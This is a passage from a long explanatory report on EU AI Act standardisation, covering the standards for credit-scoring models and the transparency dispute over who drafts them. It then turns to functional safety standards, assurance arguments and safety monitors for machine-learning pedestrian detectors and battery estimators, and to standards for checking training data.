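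EN 18286 matters less for the bank itself. Banks already follow EU rules on internal governance, and Article 17 treats compliance with those rules as sufficient for most of the quality management system. The bank must still manage risk, monitor the AI system after release and report serious incidents as the AI Act requires. A software company that sells credit-scoring models to banks needs the whole quality management system unless financial law regulates it too.

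### The standards still in draft

Most of the requirements for the credit model itself still have no cited standard. The table shows which part of the Act each document is meant to support. The stage of the cybersecurity draft comes from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), which shows a Slovenian edition dated 1 July 2026. National bodies issue such editions for comment, so the enquiry had probably begun by then.

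| Duty in the AI Act | Document | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | prEN 18228 | In enquiry, May 2026 |
| Article 10, data | prEN 18284 on dataset quality; prEN 18283 on bias | In preparation, July 2026 |
| Article 12, logging | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted to enquiry, May 2026 |
| Article 13, transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In preparation, July 2026 |
| Article 14, human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In preparation, July 2026 |
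| Article 15, cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Issued as a national draft, July 2026 |
| Article 17, quality management | EN 18286 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Article 43, conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In preparation, July 2026 |

The draft standards on data and bias, which matter most to someone wrongly refused a loan, are among the furthest from completion. The bank may use the drafts as guidance, but following them gives it no presumption of conformity. Until the Commission cites a standard on data, the bank has to show by its own reasoning that its loan records satisfy Article 10.

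Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver suitable standards, and these also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Who assesses the system

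For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. The bank checks its quality management against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for the model. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. If the model passes these checks, the bank signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the model in an EU database. No outsider has to review the model before the bank uses it, and the bank doesn't need a certificate.

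The bank is a provider even if it never sells the model, because it developed the model and put it into service under its own name. Standards don't change who carries out this assessment, but they help the bank if the financial supervisor later questions the result.

By contrast, a company that provides a biometric system, such as facial recognition for identifying people at a distance, may assess the system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, including when the standards don't exist, when the company has followed them only in part, or when the Commission has cited them with a restriction that affects the point in question. Most biometric providers will therefore need an outside assessment if the standards are still missing when the duties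 begin. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

For AI in products such as lifts and toys, the assessment follows the procedure in the law on each product, which may involve a notified body. The carmaker's pedestrian detector does not follow this route because EU law on vehicle approval governs it. The AI Act's requirements affect the detector only indirectly, when the Commission takes them into account in new rules under the vehicle laws.

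The Act lets a bank assess its own credit model, which may seem lax because a refusal can harm an applicant. According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment is limited, at least in the first phase, because certifiers have experience with product safety and AI involves different risks. The shortage of experienced AI auditors partly supports this reasoning. But under self-assessment, the supervisor is the first outsider with a duty to examine the model, possibly years after the bank began to use it.

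### The postponement of 2026

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025 it was clear that providers would not have the standards in time. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and other support, as the European Trade Union Confederation reported in its newsletter on AI standards (ETUC, 2025).

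The final law sets fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and was published in the Official Journal of the European Union. It moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026) lists "the delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons for changing the Act.

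With fixed dates, companies know when the duties begin, but the duties will apply then even if JTC 21 is late again. The bank would then have to comply without the help that the delay was meant to provide. If it already uses the credit model before December 2027, most of the duties will apply to that model only once its design changes significantly.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

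In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about building materials, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. Experts on a private committee can therefore write rules that have legal effects. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees the writing of AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate JTC 21, and asked for the committee's minutes, the experts' employers and the consultants' clients to be made public.

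Outsiders can't easily test the claim about dominance. The committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. In its reply, the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the "independents" may include consultants with clients in the industry, and the Commission has no official statistics. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years.

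Groups with less money do take part. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. ETUC chairs a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The EU pays for part of this work, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for work on standards in all fields, including AI. These groups still report that the long procedures and the cost of taking part hold them back.

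The Commission replied that companies have a central role because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude any company that provides AI systems. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to keep their names from the public, since the committee could publish each expert's employer without excluding anyone.

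Who takes part matters because some of the choices are not technical. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and 100 people in the first group and 200 in the second would default. A perfect model would approve 900 people in the first group and 800 in the second. To approve equal numbers, the bank would have to refuse 100 reliable borrowers in the first group or lend to 100 people in the second who will default. Engineers can calculate these consequences, but they aren't trained to decide whether a fair lender should aim for equal approval rates or equal accuracy. A standard on bias must either settle that question by specifying a measure or leave it to companies such as the bank.

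The Commission has limited control over such choices. It told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. Its checklist also bars standards from interpreting legal requirements, but turning "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something testable requires some interpretation. The best defence of the system is that somebody has to do this work, and that a committee with public comments and a Commission review is better than each provider deciding alone, though this is persuasive only if outsiders can follow what the committee does.

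People outside the standards bodies can currently follow little of the drafting. Under the rules of CEN and CENELEC, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work, and participants agree not to reveal who said what outside the official minutes. Finished standards are for sale. But in March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires the Commission to disclose harmonised standards on request, because they form part of EU law. According to the Commission, a standard acquires that status once the Official Journal cites it. A loan applicant has therefore had a strong case since October 2026 for obtaining EN 18286 without paying. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

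The two standards bodies responded in an annex to the Commission's reply. They pointed to the public enquiry and said they had done more to inform the public about AI than was usual for other standards. They run a website on JTC 21, and ETUC coordinates a free newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers at the time. They also described a formal vote by the members as part of the normal procedure, although AI standards have been able to skip it since October 2025.

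The shortcut was meant to help companies that faced an August 2026 deadline with no standards to follow. National bodies still vote once, at the enquiry, but groups that raised objections there get no second chance to persuade the voting members before the text can gain legal effect. The case for urgency has also weakened, because the agreement in principle on new deadlines came on 7 May 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, about a month before EN 18286 was approved. A second vote on the drafts on data and bias would use up some of the time gained by the postponement, but those drafts also contain the most contested choices.

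The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, first questioned the Commission about secrecy. In a letter of 30 April 2026, part of the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out how the Commission could legally demand more openness.

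In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She also noted its efforts to involve civil society. But she encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more open, and she attached a series of suggestions. Her office published the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

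The decision clears the Commission of administrative failure but does not settle whether private committees should make these choices. The Ombudsman can investigate only EU institutions, and her suggestions are not binding. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own confidentiality rules, so the minutes of JTC 21 will probably stay closed unless the Commission makes openness a condition of its requests or a court orders their release.

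## Functional safety standards and where machine learning breaks them

The AI Act affects the pedestrian detector only indirectly, so the carmaker's engineers mainly follow functional safety standards. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system doing its job correctly. It covers emergency braking, because a person may die if the brakes don't respond. It doesn't cover a soft bonnet, which also protects pedestrians but has no function to perform.

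IEC 61508 is the parent standard for electrical and electronic systems in every industry. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains that engineers following its approach first look for a design without the hazard, then add protective devices, and finally inform users about the remaining danger. Functional safety concerns the protective devices. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Aircraft software has a separate standard, DO-178C, which aviation authorities accept as a way to show that software is fit to fly.

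### From the hazard to the code and back

The vocabulary differs between the three standards, but the work follows much the same order:

1. Engineers list the ways in which the system could cause harm.
2. They give each hazard an integrity level, which sets how rigorous the remaining work must be.
3. They break the safety goals down into requirements, until every piece of code serves a requirement.
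4. They test in the opposite direction, from single pieces of code up to the whole product.
5. An independent person or body assesses the result.

IEC 61508 has four integrity levels. For functions that run continuously, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows fewer than one in 100 million hours. ISO 26262 has levels A to D, with D the strictest, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. In aviation, A is the strictest level, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, and E is for failures with no effect on safety.

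Failure rates suit hardware, whose parts break at random. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that software errors come instead from wrong requirements or coding mistakes, and that nobody can test software exhaustively. The standards therefore regulate how people write and check software. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reports that the standard lists 75 software techniques and grades how strongly it recommends each one by integrity level. At level C, for example, it highly recommends graceful degradation, which keeps a reduced service running after a fault. At level D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

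Suppose the carmaker's safety goal is that the car brakes whenever it is about to hit a pedestrian. One requirement under this goal might be that the brake software sends its command within 100 milliseconds of a pedestrian signal. The requirement inherits the highest integrity level of the goals it serves. A programmer writes a function to meet the requirement, and a reviewer can compare the two. Testing starts with the function, then moves to the brake computer and finally to the car on a track.

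Engineers write these tests from the requirements and then measure code coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. A line that never ran may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code has no purpose. Under DO-178C, tests at level C must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

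How independent the assessor must be also depends on the level. For a car function at level D, the assessor must come from outside the department responsible for the work, but may belong to the same company. An aircraft maker also has to satisfy the aviation authority.

### Grading a missed pedestrian

Under ISO 26262, a team grades each hazardous event on three scales. Severity (S) runs from 0, for no injuries, to 3, for fatal ones. Exposure (E) runs from 0 to 4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would do harm. Controllability (C) runs from 0, when drivers can generally avoid the harm, to 3, when an average driver can hardly do so or not at all. If any grade is zero, quality management is enough. Otherwise, as Schildbach notes, the level follows from the sum:

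The ratings for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) are added together to find the required safety level. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives level C, 8 gives level B and 7 gives level A. A total of 6 or less requires only quality management.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) analyses two hazards of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that the researchers built for a driving simulator. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, they judged that both severity and controllability are very high, since the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for no reason, they judged that the result can also be fatal and that the driver has no chance to counteract it. They gave no exposure grades. The table puts their judgements on the ISO scales, with the assumption that the car passes pedestrians on almost every trip (E4) and has another car close behind somewhat less often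 (E3). It also adds a driverless case.

| Hazard | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian, with a driver | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| Missed pedestrian, driverless car | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Needless braking, car close behind | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |

Needless braking gets a higher level than a missed pedestrian because the driver can do less about it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) likewise lists some types of unwanted braking as examples of level D and others of level C.

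The first row assumes that the driver is watching the road. Salay and colleagues warn that drivers may become complacent if they think an assistant is smarter than it is. If complacency raises the controllability grade from 1 to 2, the level rises from B to C, even though the detector hasn't changed. A carmaker that grades the hazard before launch may therefore set the level too low, particularly if the detector works well enough that drivers trust it.

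Trained engineers seem to agree fairly well on such grades. In *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two safety engineers reviewed each of 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about cars that drive off or accelerate unintentionally. The two agreed on about 90% of the entries. Two teams starting from scratch would probably agree less, because these reviewers had calibrated their judgements beforehand and were checking existing analyses.

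Language models did much worse on the same cases. GPT-5.5, the best of nine, had an average F1 score of 0.26 across the integrity levels. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they assigned 41% of the hazards at levels A to C to ordinary quality management, compared with 15% when they answered directly. Controllability was a major source of errors. Stronger models have appeared since, but a carmaker that uses one to draft its hazard analysis should still have engineers check those grades.

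### Weights without requirements

The chain from goal to code breaks when a trained network replaces the code. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the statement of concerns by the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, compares existing aerospace standards with the way engineers develop machine learning. According to its summary, certification has relied on software that people design for other people to read, with source code they can trace to functional requirements. In machine learning, an algorithm produces the detailed design from data, and people can't directly understand that design or trace it to what the system is supposed to do.

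Suppose one of the detector's millions of weights is 0.0317. A reviewer can't trace that value to a requirement or tell whether changing it to 0.0318 would matter. If the carmaker retrains the network, even on the same images, the weights may be quite different although the network behaves much as before, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

Salay and colleagues had described a related problem for cars in 2017. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers fully specify what a component should do, and a training set cannot replace a full specification because it is always incomplete. Some functions may be impossible to specify fully. Software can usefully reject any supposed pedestrian who is nine feet tall or more, but a rule that pedestrians stand on two legs would exclude wheelchair users, and other rules would have exceptions too. People seem to learn such categories partly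 from examples, so Salay and colleagues suggest that recognising pedestrians may require machine learning.

Code coverage fails for a different reason. The program that runs a simple network consists of a few loops:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron j in the layer:
        total = bias[j]
        for each input i:
            total = total + weight[i][j] * input[i]
        output[j] = max(0, total)
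```

A single test image makes the computer execute every line, so statement coverage is already 100%. A network with one neuron shows how little this establishes. Its two inputs are the contrast of a shape against its background and the shape's height, both between 0 and 1. Training has set their weights to 2 and 1 and the bias to −2. The program reports a pedestrian if the output is above zero.

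- At noon, a pedestrian has contrast 0.9 and height 1. The total is 2 × 0.9 + 1 − 2 = 0.8, and the program reports a pedestrian.
- At dusk, the same pedestrian has contrast 0.3. The total is 2 × 0.3 + 1 − 2 = −0.4, the output is 0, and the program reports nobody.

The noon test alone runs all the code. Adding a picture of an empty road would test both outcomes of the last line but still leave dusk untested. In a hand-written program, a special rule for dusk would probably be a separate branch, and the coverage report would show that no test had reached it. In the network, the same lines and weights handle both noon and dusk. Coverage can still reveal untested code in the software that loads and runs the network, but it measures very little of what the network has learned.

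Many older techniques remain useful. Salay and colleagues examined the 34 techniques in ISO 26262 that apply to individual software units. Testing at boundary values works unchanged, because the tester needs only inputs and outputs. Engineers can also inject faults into a network by cutting connections or changing weights. A walk-through, in which colleagues review the code together, would need adapting. A rule against using the same variable name twice has no equivalent in a network.

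### Sorting AI by use and technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, was a first attempt to extend functional safety to AI in all industries. It notes that some existing standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions. The report contains only guidance.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises how TR 5469 classifies AI by usage level and technology class. Usage levels describe what the AI does. At level A1, it makes automatic decisions within a safety system. At level D, the last of six, it is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two. Technology classes describe how far existing methods apply. Engineers can use existing standards to develop and review class I systems fully, class II systems partly, and class III systems not at all.

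A model that follows a well-understood physical law may belong to class I. The pedestrian detector, a large network trained on images, would be class II at best. If its output alone triggers the brakes, its usage level is A1, so it is a difficult case on both scales.

Flehmig and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing level D. Their model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels, so that operators can act early. A conventional controller stops the fuelling if the hydrogen reaches the concentration at which it can burn. If the model is wrong, the operators may stop fuelling unnecessarily, but the automatic shutdown still works. This design is possible because a simple sensor can measure hydrogen. Flehmig and colleagues point out that a conventional controller may be unable to process images reliably.

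ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440. One draft, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples of application. Its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development.

### Danger without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error. If the detector misses a child at dusk because its training images showed mostly daylight, nothing has malfunctioned in this sense, since the network is working as its engineers built it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It includes weaknesses in performance and gaps in the specification, but not deliberate attacks.

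Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness, such as low sun or a pedestrian half hidden by a van. Borg and colleagues describe verification as testing the system in known hazardous situations, and validation as searching for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, the team changes the system or restricts where it may operate, then repeats the analysis.

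The team also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes one way to do this, which splits the probability of a dangerous event in two:

P(situation and dangerous behaviour) = P(situation) × P(dangerous behaviour, given the situation)

Suppose a person steps out between vans at dusk once in every 10,000 kilometres, and the carmaker accepts one missed pedestrian in this situation per 10 million kilometres. The detector can then miss at most one such person in 1,000. This gives engineers a testable target, but both starting figures may be wrong. The calculation also omits situations nobody has thought of, which may account for most of the risk for a car in city traffic.

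### ISO/PAS 8800 and the assurance argument

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), a publicly available specification from ISO, combines the two approaches. It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to address weaknesses in performance. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who pass safety requirements down to the AI team.

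The AI team turns these requirements into measurable ones for the model. It chooses an architecture and assembles data, then trains the model, tests it and analyses its errors. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the software tools used in training, as well as monitoring and retraining after release. If the model cannot meet a requirement, the AI team goes back to the vehicle engineers, who might lower the car's maximum speed or add a radar so that the car depends less on the model.

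In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO concedes that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. The document instead focuses on helping each project build an assurance argument, which is a structured case, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

For the detector, the main claim might be that missed pedestrians create no unreasonable risk on city streets at up to 50 km/h. The team supports this with smaller claims, such as that the training images represent those streets and that the detector met its target in dusk tests. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as an analysis of the images or a test report. The team should also state its assumptions, such as a clean camera lens, and explain why they are reasonable.

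Under the older approach, the assessor can check whether a requirement has matching code and a passed test. With an assurance argument, the assessor has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim, and two competent assessors may disagree. The team that wrote the argument also has a reason to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The advantage is that a critic can challenge a written argument at a particular point, for instance by showing that none of the images were taken in rain.

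### Building an argument with AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives more detailed instructions for building such an argument. Its name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Borg and colleagues applied it to SMIRK and published the complete argument. It has six stages:

1. Scope. The team decides which safety requirements the learned component must fulfil.
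2. Safety requirements. It translates them into requirements for the model.
3. Data. It specifies and collects separate datasets for development, internal tests and verification.
4. Learning. It trains a model and tests it internally.
5. Verification. It tests the model on data that had no influence on training.
6. Deployment. It installs the model in the system and tests the two together.

Each stage produces documents and part of the argument, and the team goes back a stage when a requirement fails. The whole process produces 34 items of evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, where plans for training and testing replace the fixed datasets.

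SMIRK is meant to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Its requirements turn this general goal into numerical targets. When an object is less than four seconds from impact, the network must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image.

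The last requirement is stricter than it looks. If the network missed 7% of pedestrians in each image and its errors in successive images were independent, the chance of at most one miss in five images would be 0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴, or about 96%, below the required 99%. In practice, a pedestrian the network misses in one image is probably hard to see in the next as well, so the team has to test whole sequences.

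Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed in tests that it worked for SMIRK. The tests show that the target was achievable, but they are weaker evidence that 93% is safe enough. SMIRK is a small system, restricted to simulated country roads and upright pedestrians, but it still needed a large safety case. Borg and colleagues also warned that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

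### A battery estimator under ISO/PAS 8800

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explored how an independent assessor could apply ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262. Their example was a neural network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

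They first assigned the network to ISO/PAS 8800 and the conventional parts, including software that prepares the input, to ISO 26262. They then proposed a simple monitor that tracks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats.

To test the network, they simulated broken sensors by fixing one bit of an input at 0 or 1 and comparing the new estimates with the originals. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates, followed by current and then temperature, even though fixing a bit at 0 distorted the temperature data most.

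Some faults had no effect for part of the discharge. The network receives each input as a number between 0 and 1. If the eleventh bit of the voltage sticks at 1, a value of 0.6 stays the same, but 0.4 becomes 1.6. This fault therefore had no effect until the battery fell below about 44% charge, so a test on a full battery would have missed it.

A simple check could reject 1.6 as out of range. But if the same bit sticks at 0, 0.6 turns into 0.15, which is within range. Skoglund and colleagues concluded that detecting such errors is critical, but they left evaluating the monitor for later work. They also tested only discharging, although overcharging is the main danger. The study gives an assessor a plausible division of labour and a useful test, but it does not show that the complete estimator is safe.

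### Putting a safety monitor around the model

The monitor in the battery example is an old idea in functional safety. A complex component performs the task, and a simpler one overrides it when its output becomes dangerous. Skoglund and colleagues explain that this design is appealing because engineers can assign the safety requirements to the simple component, which they know how to develop to a high integrity level.

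A monitor might stop charging whenever a battery cell exceeds 4.2 volts. A programmer can write this rule in a few lines, trace it to a requirement and test it on both sides of the limit. Code coverage is a meaningful measure for this rule. If the voltage sensor and the switch also work, engineers can show that charging stops above 4.2 volts whatever the network estimates, without having to understand the network.

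The proof holds only if the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure of the network. Otherwise, as Skoglund and colleagues note, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network. The monitor also needs a safe action to take. A charger can switch off safely, but a driverless car in fast traffic can't. In the Cruise accident, the taxi followed its programmed response and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian along.

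In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor's rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without giving a warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 images. The monitor detected the loss because it had been tracking that person over time.

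In the other two cases, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the detector must never call a real pedestrian a statue. Engineers can check this rule in simulation, where each object's identity is recorded. On the road, the monitor would need to recognise pedestrians on its own, which is the task the carmaker gave to the network.

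Yang and Wang also suggest that a monitor developed to level B could help a network perform a level D function. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a requirement between two sufficiently independent components, but the permitted splits for level D are B with B, C with A, or D with quality management. A network paired with a level B monitor would therefore still have to reach level B. The network would need no integrity level only if the monitor reached level D and could meet the safety requirement alone.

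Other monitors, such as radar, can do part of the monitoring. Radar can detect a solid object ahead without a neural network, and the car could brake for every such object. But it would also brake for traffic cones, and needless braking is a hazard with its own integrity level. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. If the rate were 1%, 100,000 cars that each met ten such scenarios a day would have 10,000 false alarms daily.

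Salay and colleagues recommend comparing several networks with different designs and training data, since disagreement between them may reveal an error. This should catch some failures, but Schildbach cites studies in which independent teams wrote the same program and made the same mistakes. Networks whose training images all lack dusk scenes could well make the same errors at dusk. A monitor is worth having for the pedestrian detector, but most of the safety case still has to rest on evidence about the network.

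### Aviation's answer: limit the use

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is more cautious in its draft guideline, ARP6983/ED-324. The draft introduces the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat it as a single unit for assurance. In a system that finds the runway in camera images, for example, the constituent might include the network and the software that scales each image, but not the pilot's display.

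This boundary lets an aircraft maker keep its existing standards for the rest of the aircraft. Engineers still analyse hazards at the system level and derive requirements for the constituent's performance and data. Within the constituent, they work to new objectives for learning and need more evidence when a failure would have more serious effects. The committee treats safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds with an accepted error rate.

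The August 2025 draft limits the first issue to supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples, and to models that stop learning before they enter service. Engineers may use the guideline only up to assurance level C, which covers failures that noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. It doesn't apply if a failure could destroy the aircraft. Comparable limits apply to air traffic systems on the ground. The first issue also excludes information security and human factors.

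The committee justifies these limits on the grounds that the technology is new. The limits keep an untested assurance method out of functions whose failure could cause the worst accidents, which are also the functions where a reliable method would matter most. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments.

The guideline, ED-324, has missed its planned publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft in December 2026, with 31 December as the new target. The committee wants to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue, and a study of it is due in June 2027. Publication alone will not settle what an aircraft maker has to show, because the authorities decide what evidence they accept. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) found that American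 and European regulators were still developing different policies and verification methods.

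## Checking the training data

In ordinary software, an assessor can compare a function with its written requirement. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) says that machine-learning models typically lack such requirements and design specifications. The training data partly take their place. The pedestrian detector has no written rule for what a person looks like, so the network learns this from images in which labellers have drawn boxes around people.

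Many design decisions are therefore made in the data. The labelling instructions must specify whether a person in a wheelchair, a child in a pushchair or a mannequin in a shop window gets a box. If the labellers leave out wheelchair users, the detector will probably learn to ignore them, even though no engineer chose that. A reviewer can find this mistake by checking the images and the instructions, but not by reading the code.

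*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposed adding data checks to the ISO 26262 process that would require a team to verify its dataset against written requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 now contains such checks and, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), moves the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and the tools. However, checking the data won't correct a wrong safety target from the vehicle engineers.

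### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 11 requires the team to define a life cycle for its datasets. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists four records that the team must produce: a description of the life cycle, a specification of the dataset requirements, evidence from the safety analyses, and evidence of what each stage produced. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe methods for the individual stages. For the pedestrian detector, the stages might look like this:

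1. Safety analysis. The team looks for weaknesses in the data that could make the detector violate a safety requirement. One method applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each kind of data, which brings up cases such as no pedestrians at night or wrong boxes around children. The record lists each weakness with its cause and possible effect, and a reviewer checks that every serious one has a countermeasure. The team repeats the analysis during the next three stages.
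2. Requirements. The record is the dataset requirements specification. Reviewers check that each entry is clear, feasible and testable. They also check that every safety requirement for the model has matching dataset requirements and that every dataset requirement serves a safety requirement, a two-way link that *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes as critical.
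3. Design. A design document states where the images will come from, what the team will note about each one (such as the weather) and how it will divide them between training and testing. Reviewers compare this plan with the requirements and check that the two sets are independent. If neighbouring frames of one video end up in both, the test partly measures memory.
4. Implementation. The team collects and labels the images. It keeps the dataset, the labelling instructions and a log of the work, and a second person checks a random sample of the labels.
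5. Verification. The team compares the dataset with its specification and files a report. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the specification calls for at least 10,000 images, all fully labelled. A set of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 have labels.
6. Validation. Engineers check whether the data suit the intended use, for instance by training a model and trying it in realistic scenes. If the model mistakes shadows for obstacles, the validation report should trace the error to the data, and the team adds scenes with strong shadows.
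7. Maintenance. A version history records each change and the reason for it. The team compares new images from the road with the dataset to detect drift, and after a change it repeats the checks that the change could affect.

Teams can violate independence without noticing. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test sets often contain the same places. When the researchers separated the sets by location, the measured performance of mapping software dropped significantly.

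Hawkins's worked example, a road-sign detector for British roads, shows how much judgement the checks involve. The team has about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes. It accepts images from a different camera because that camera has the same resolution and comparable performance. The dataset must also contain equal numbers of every British sign. Warnings about particular wild animals are rare in the data, so the team merges them into one class. This balances the dataset, but it means the model can't tell those warnings apart. The change may be harmless, but an assessor who reads only "requirement met" in the report won't know about it.

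### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

ISO/PAS 8800 is for road vehicles, but the ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data for machine learning in any field, including the bank's loan records. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), contains the quality measures. It extends older standards for data in ordinary software and lists 23 characteristics of data quality, including accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness.

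Most of the measures are fractions. The team divides the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which it applies. In the bank's March dataset, 1.3% of the loans had no income recorded, so the completeness of the income column is 0.987, above the bank's own minimum of 0.98.

Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality. The text from iTeh Standards requires an organisation to document its data work, keep records of its staff's skills, and track each data problem until someone resolves or escalates it. A company may resolve a problem by narrowing the project. For example, if the carmaker can't get enough night-time images, it could restrict the detector to daylight.

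An organisation can assess itself against part 3 or have an outsider do it, and the certification company SGS already offers certification. But part 3 defines no metrics, so such a certificate, like one for ISO/IEC 42001, would not show how good a particular dataset is. Part 4, also in the iTeh Standards catalogue, describes a process of planning, evaluation and improvement, followed by a check on the process itself, and includes guidance on labelling.

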